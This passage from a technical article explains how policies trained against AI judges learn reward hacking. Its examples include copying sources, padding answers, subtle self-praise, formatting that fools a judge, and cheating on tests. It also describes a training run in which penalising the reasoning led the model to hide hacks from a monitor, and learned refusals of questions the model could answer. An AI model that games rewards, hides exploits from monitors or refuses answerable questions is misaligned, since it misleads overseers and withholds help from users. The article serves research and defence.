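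Errors about a category had a very different effect. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of these correctly, but a judge with a strict threshold rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama was tested on new questions. It replied "I don't know" to 98% of those about former capitals it had known before training, but still answered almost all the questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right former capital 94% of the time.

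Strictness explains some of this. An answer key with random rejections, set so that the policy abstained equally often, made Llama refuse 50% of the former capitals. To isolate the effect of the 12 answers, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12. Llama refused 31% of the former capitals when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were.

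The policy can also exaggerate a difference in how the judge treats two kinds of question. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained on its scores refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. This split could not have been predicted from the judge's error rates.

The loss did not show up in the overall figures. Policies trained by the strict judges refused to answer 25.5 of every 100 new questions even though they knew the answers, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. Taking a majority vote of five judges did not help either, since the vote still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. To detect the loss, a tester would have to count refusals separately for each kind of question and compare the counts with the untrained model's.

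### Missing scores

An average can also mislead when it excludes items for which the judge returned no usable score or the model returned no usable answer. In one comparison in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), an open judge left up to 58 of 817 items ungraded, and the reported rates exclude them.

Ungraded items can change the pass rate only by a limited amount. Suppose the judge grades 759 of the 817 items and passes 455, or 59.9%. The true pass rate under this judge would be 55.7% if all 58 missing items deserved to fail, and 62.8% if they all deserved to pass. A difference between two models smaller than this 7.1-point range could come entirely from the missing items.

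Missing answers can decide a ranking. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) tested models on 285 questions about policy documents. Gemma had the highest answer score when only submitted answers counted, and the lowest when missing answers counted as zero. Haiku answered every question, so its score did not change.

Missing scores can distort training. Suppose the program drops unscored answers from the group of eight. Training then penalizes poor answers that the judge scores but not those it cannot parse, so the policy can learn to produce more answers that the judge cannot parse. If the judge fails most often on long or garbled answers, these may become more common while the average score rises. Giving every missing score a zero prevents this but penalizes good answers that the judge fails to score. A reasonable compromise is to run the judge again, give a zero only if it fails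 repeatedly, and report the number of failures at every step. If that number rises during training, a developer should read the unscored answers before trusting the average.

### Rewards for copying and padding

Developers often reward one measurable part of quality, such as whether a source supports each sentence. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies this practice in systems that search for relevant passages and write an answer from them. The usual measure, faithfulness, is the share of the answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages.

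If a system writes five sentences and the passages support four, it scores 80%. It can reach 100% by correcting the fifth sentence, but also by deleting it or by copying all five sentences from the passages, neither of which requires understanding the question. In the study, the usual training methods all raised the reward, but two AI judges that compared whole answers didn't prefer any of the resulting models to the original.

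Padding can have the same effect. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a reward, FactGRPO, that counts every supported claim and gives little weight to relevance, so true but irrelevant claims raise it. The trained model's accuracy rose from 3.4% to 5.2% on one set of factual questions but dropped sharply on another, TruthfulQA. The drop appeared with both of the study's judges, so a quirk of one judge probably doesn't explain it.

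Training on an imperfect measure can still work. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a search system on rubrics based on experts' judgments. The system's answers also improved according to two judges that were not used in training. The gains were small, for example from 0.637 to 0.648 on one judge's scale, but they appeared in every comparison.

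### Checks that become targets

After discovering such a loophole, a developer may want to subtract points whenever a check detects it. Suppose a check recognises blunt self-praise but not a subtler form, which earns a slightly smaller bonus from the judge:

| Answer | Deserved score | Judge's score | Flagged? | Score with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | no | 0.6 |
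| Blunt self-praise | 0.3 | 0.8 | yes | 0.3 |
| Subtle self-praise | 0.3 | 0.7 | no | 0.7 |

Without the penalty, training favours blunt self-praise, which the check flags. Adding the penalty shifts training towards subtle self-praise, which the check misses. The flags then disappear, as they would if the policy had become honest, so a falling number of flags no longer shows which of the two has happened.

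*Copying Is Not Grounding* reports that a penalty for copying made a model decline to answer most questions. A more general penalty, for departing too far from the original model's behaviour, kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. A developer who tracked only copying would have counted both penalties as successes.

Google made a similar discovery by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

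During the run, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

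We can roughly estimate how this affects a monitor that reads the reasoning by assuming that there were 100 hacks at the start and that their number also rose by 26%.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Hacks visible to the monitor fall by about 10%, but hidden ones quadruple, so the total rises by a quarter. The monitor can now catch at most 64% of hacks, down from 89%. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

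A check can still be worth using in training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first trained two models against each other. One tried to earn high rewards by exploiting a reward model, and the other, the auditor, learned to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The researchers then froze the auditor and used it to reduce the rewards for suspicious answers while they trained a new policy.

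With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training raised sycophancy from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the auditor, it rose only to 36.4%, and the model was almost as helpful. In a programming task, the share of solutions that cheated on the tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% without the auditor and to 18.4% with it. These figures come from separate tests, so they are better evidence than the auditor's own verdicts would be. Practice against an opponent's attempts to evade it may have made the auditor harder to fool. Even with the auditor, though, cheating was almost five times as common as before training, because some of it still earned enough reward to persist.

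### What to keep out of training

A developer should keep some checks out of the policy's training. It is reasonable to penalize a fault that a program can verify completely, such as a missing answer. If a check detects a fault only partly, the developer needs a second check that never affects the reward. Known-answer items can serve as the second check if they stay out of the training data, and so can human grades of a sample of answers.

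Such a check can be as simple as a text search. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a small model whose accuracy on unseen factual questions, as scored by an AI judge, jumped from about 5% to about 95% around step 400 of training. The model had learned a style with headings, bullet points and phrases such as "Key context:". Only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. That is about 6% of all responses, so the model's real accuracy had probably hardly changed. A text search misses correct answers that are worded differently, but that could not explain a gap this large.

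Another option is to evaluate the policy with a separate judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used three judges from outside the training judge's model family. Using several judges reduces the dependence on one, but a panel can share an error, as the five judges did in Yue and Vance's study, and a policy can fool even a stronger outside judge, as happened in Liu and colleagues' training runs.

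A check can become a target even if its result never enters the reward. Suppose a developer discards any judge that fails a test and trains a replacement, but the training method keeps producing the same bias. If the test has 80% power, each biased judge has a 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, if the results are independent. If one passes, the developer would deploy a biased judge with a good test result. To guard against this, the developer can count the failed attempts and run a fresh test on the judge that passed.

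### What to monitor during training

Having the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers reveals only changes in the judge, but here the policy changes, not the judge. So the developer has to collect new answers from the policy at regular intervals during training.

The most direct measure is the gap between the judge's scores and trusted grades for the same answers. People might grade 100 answers at each of ten steps during training. If the difference between the judge's score and theirs has a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average gap is 0.025. A rise to 0.08, the lowest threshold Wang and colleagues used, would be about three standard errors. The first batch shows the gap before training, since people may already grade more harshly than the judge.

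The developer should also read a separate sample of the highest-scoring answers. If 1% of answers use an exploit that makes a reward five times as likely, as in *Maco-RL*, about 5% of the rewarded answers will use it. The developer would then need to read about 60 rewarded answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, compared with about 300 answers chosen at random.

A judge can reread such answers under stricter instructions. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly wrote that its answers met the rubric even when the required explanation was missing, and the judge often accepted these claims. The researchers then had the judge quote supporting text for each criterion, and removed the credit if the quotation was absent, was only a heading or only asked for an answer. Scores fell under the stricter grading. The original judge also often gave full marks to every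 answer to a prompt. When that happens, all the pushes are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, so the share of prompts whose answers all receive the same score is also worth recording.

Counting words and phrases would probably have drawn attention to the model's overuse of "goblin" earlier, but such counts need a strict threshold. With 10,000 words and a false positive rate of one in 1,000, each check would flag about ten words by chance. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same task narrows the list, and a person can then separate overused words, such as "pigeon", from legitimate ones, such as "frog". The developer should run the same counts on answers from settings where the reward does not apply, since the overuse of "goblin" spread to those answers too.

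Developers should count refusals and missing scores separately for each kind of question, because the overall rate can stay level even if the policy stops answering one kind entirely. Finally, any answers that will train a later model should be stored with a record of the judge and reward that selected them. If someone finds a fault in the reward, the developer can then remove the answers selected with it from the next model's training data without guessing which words to search for.
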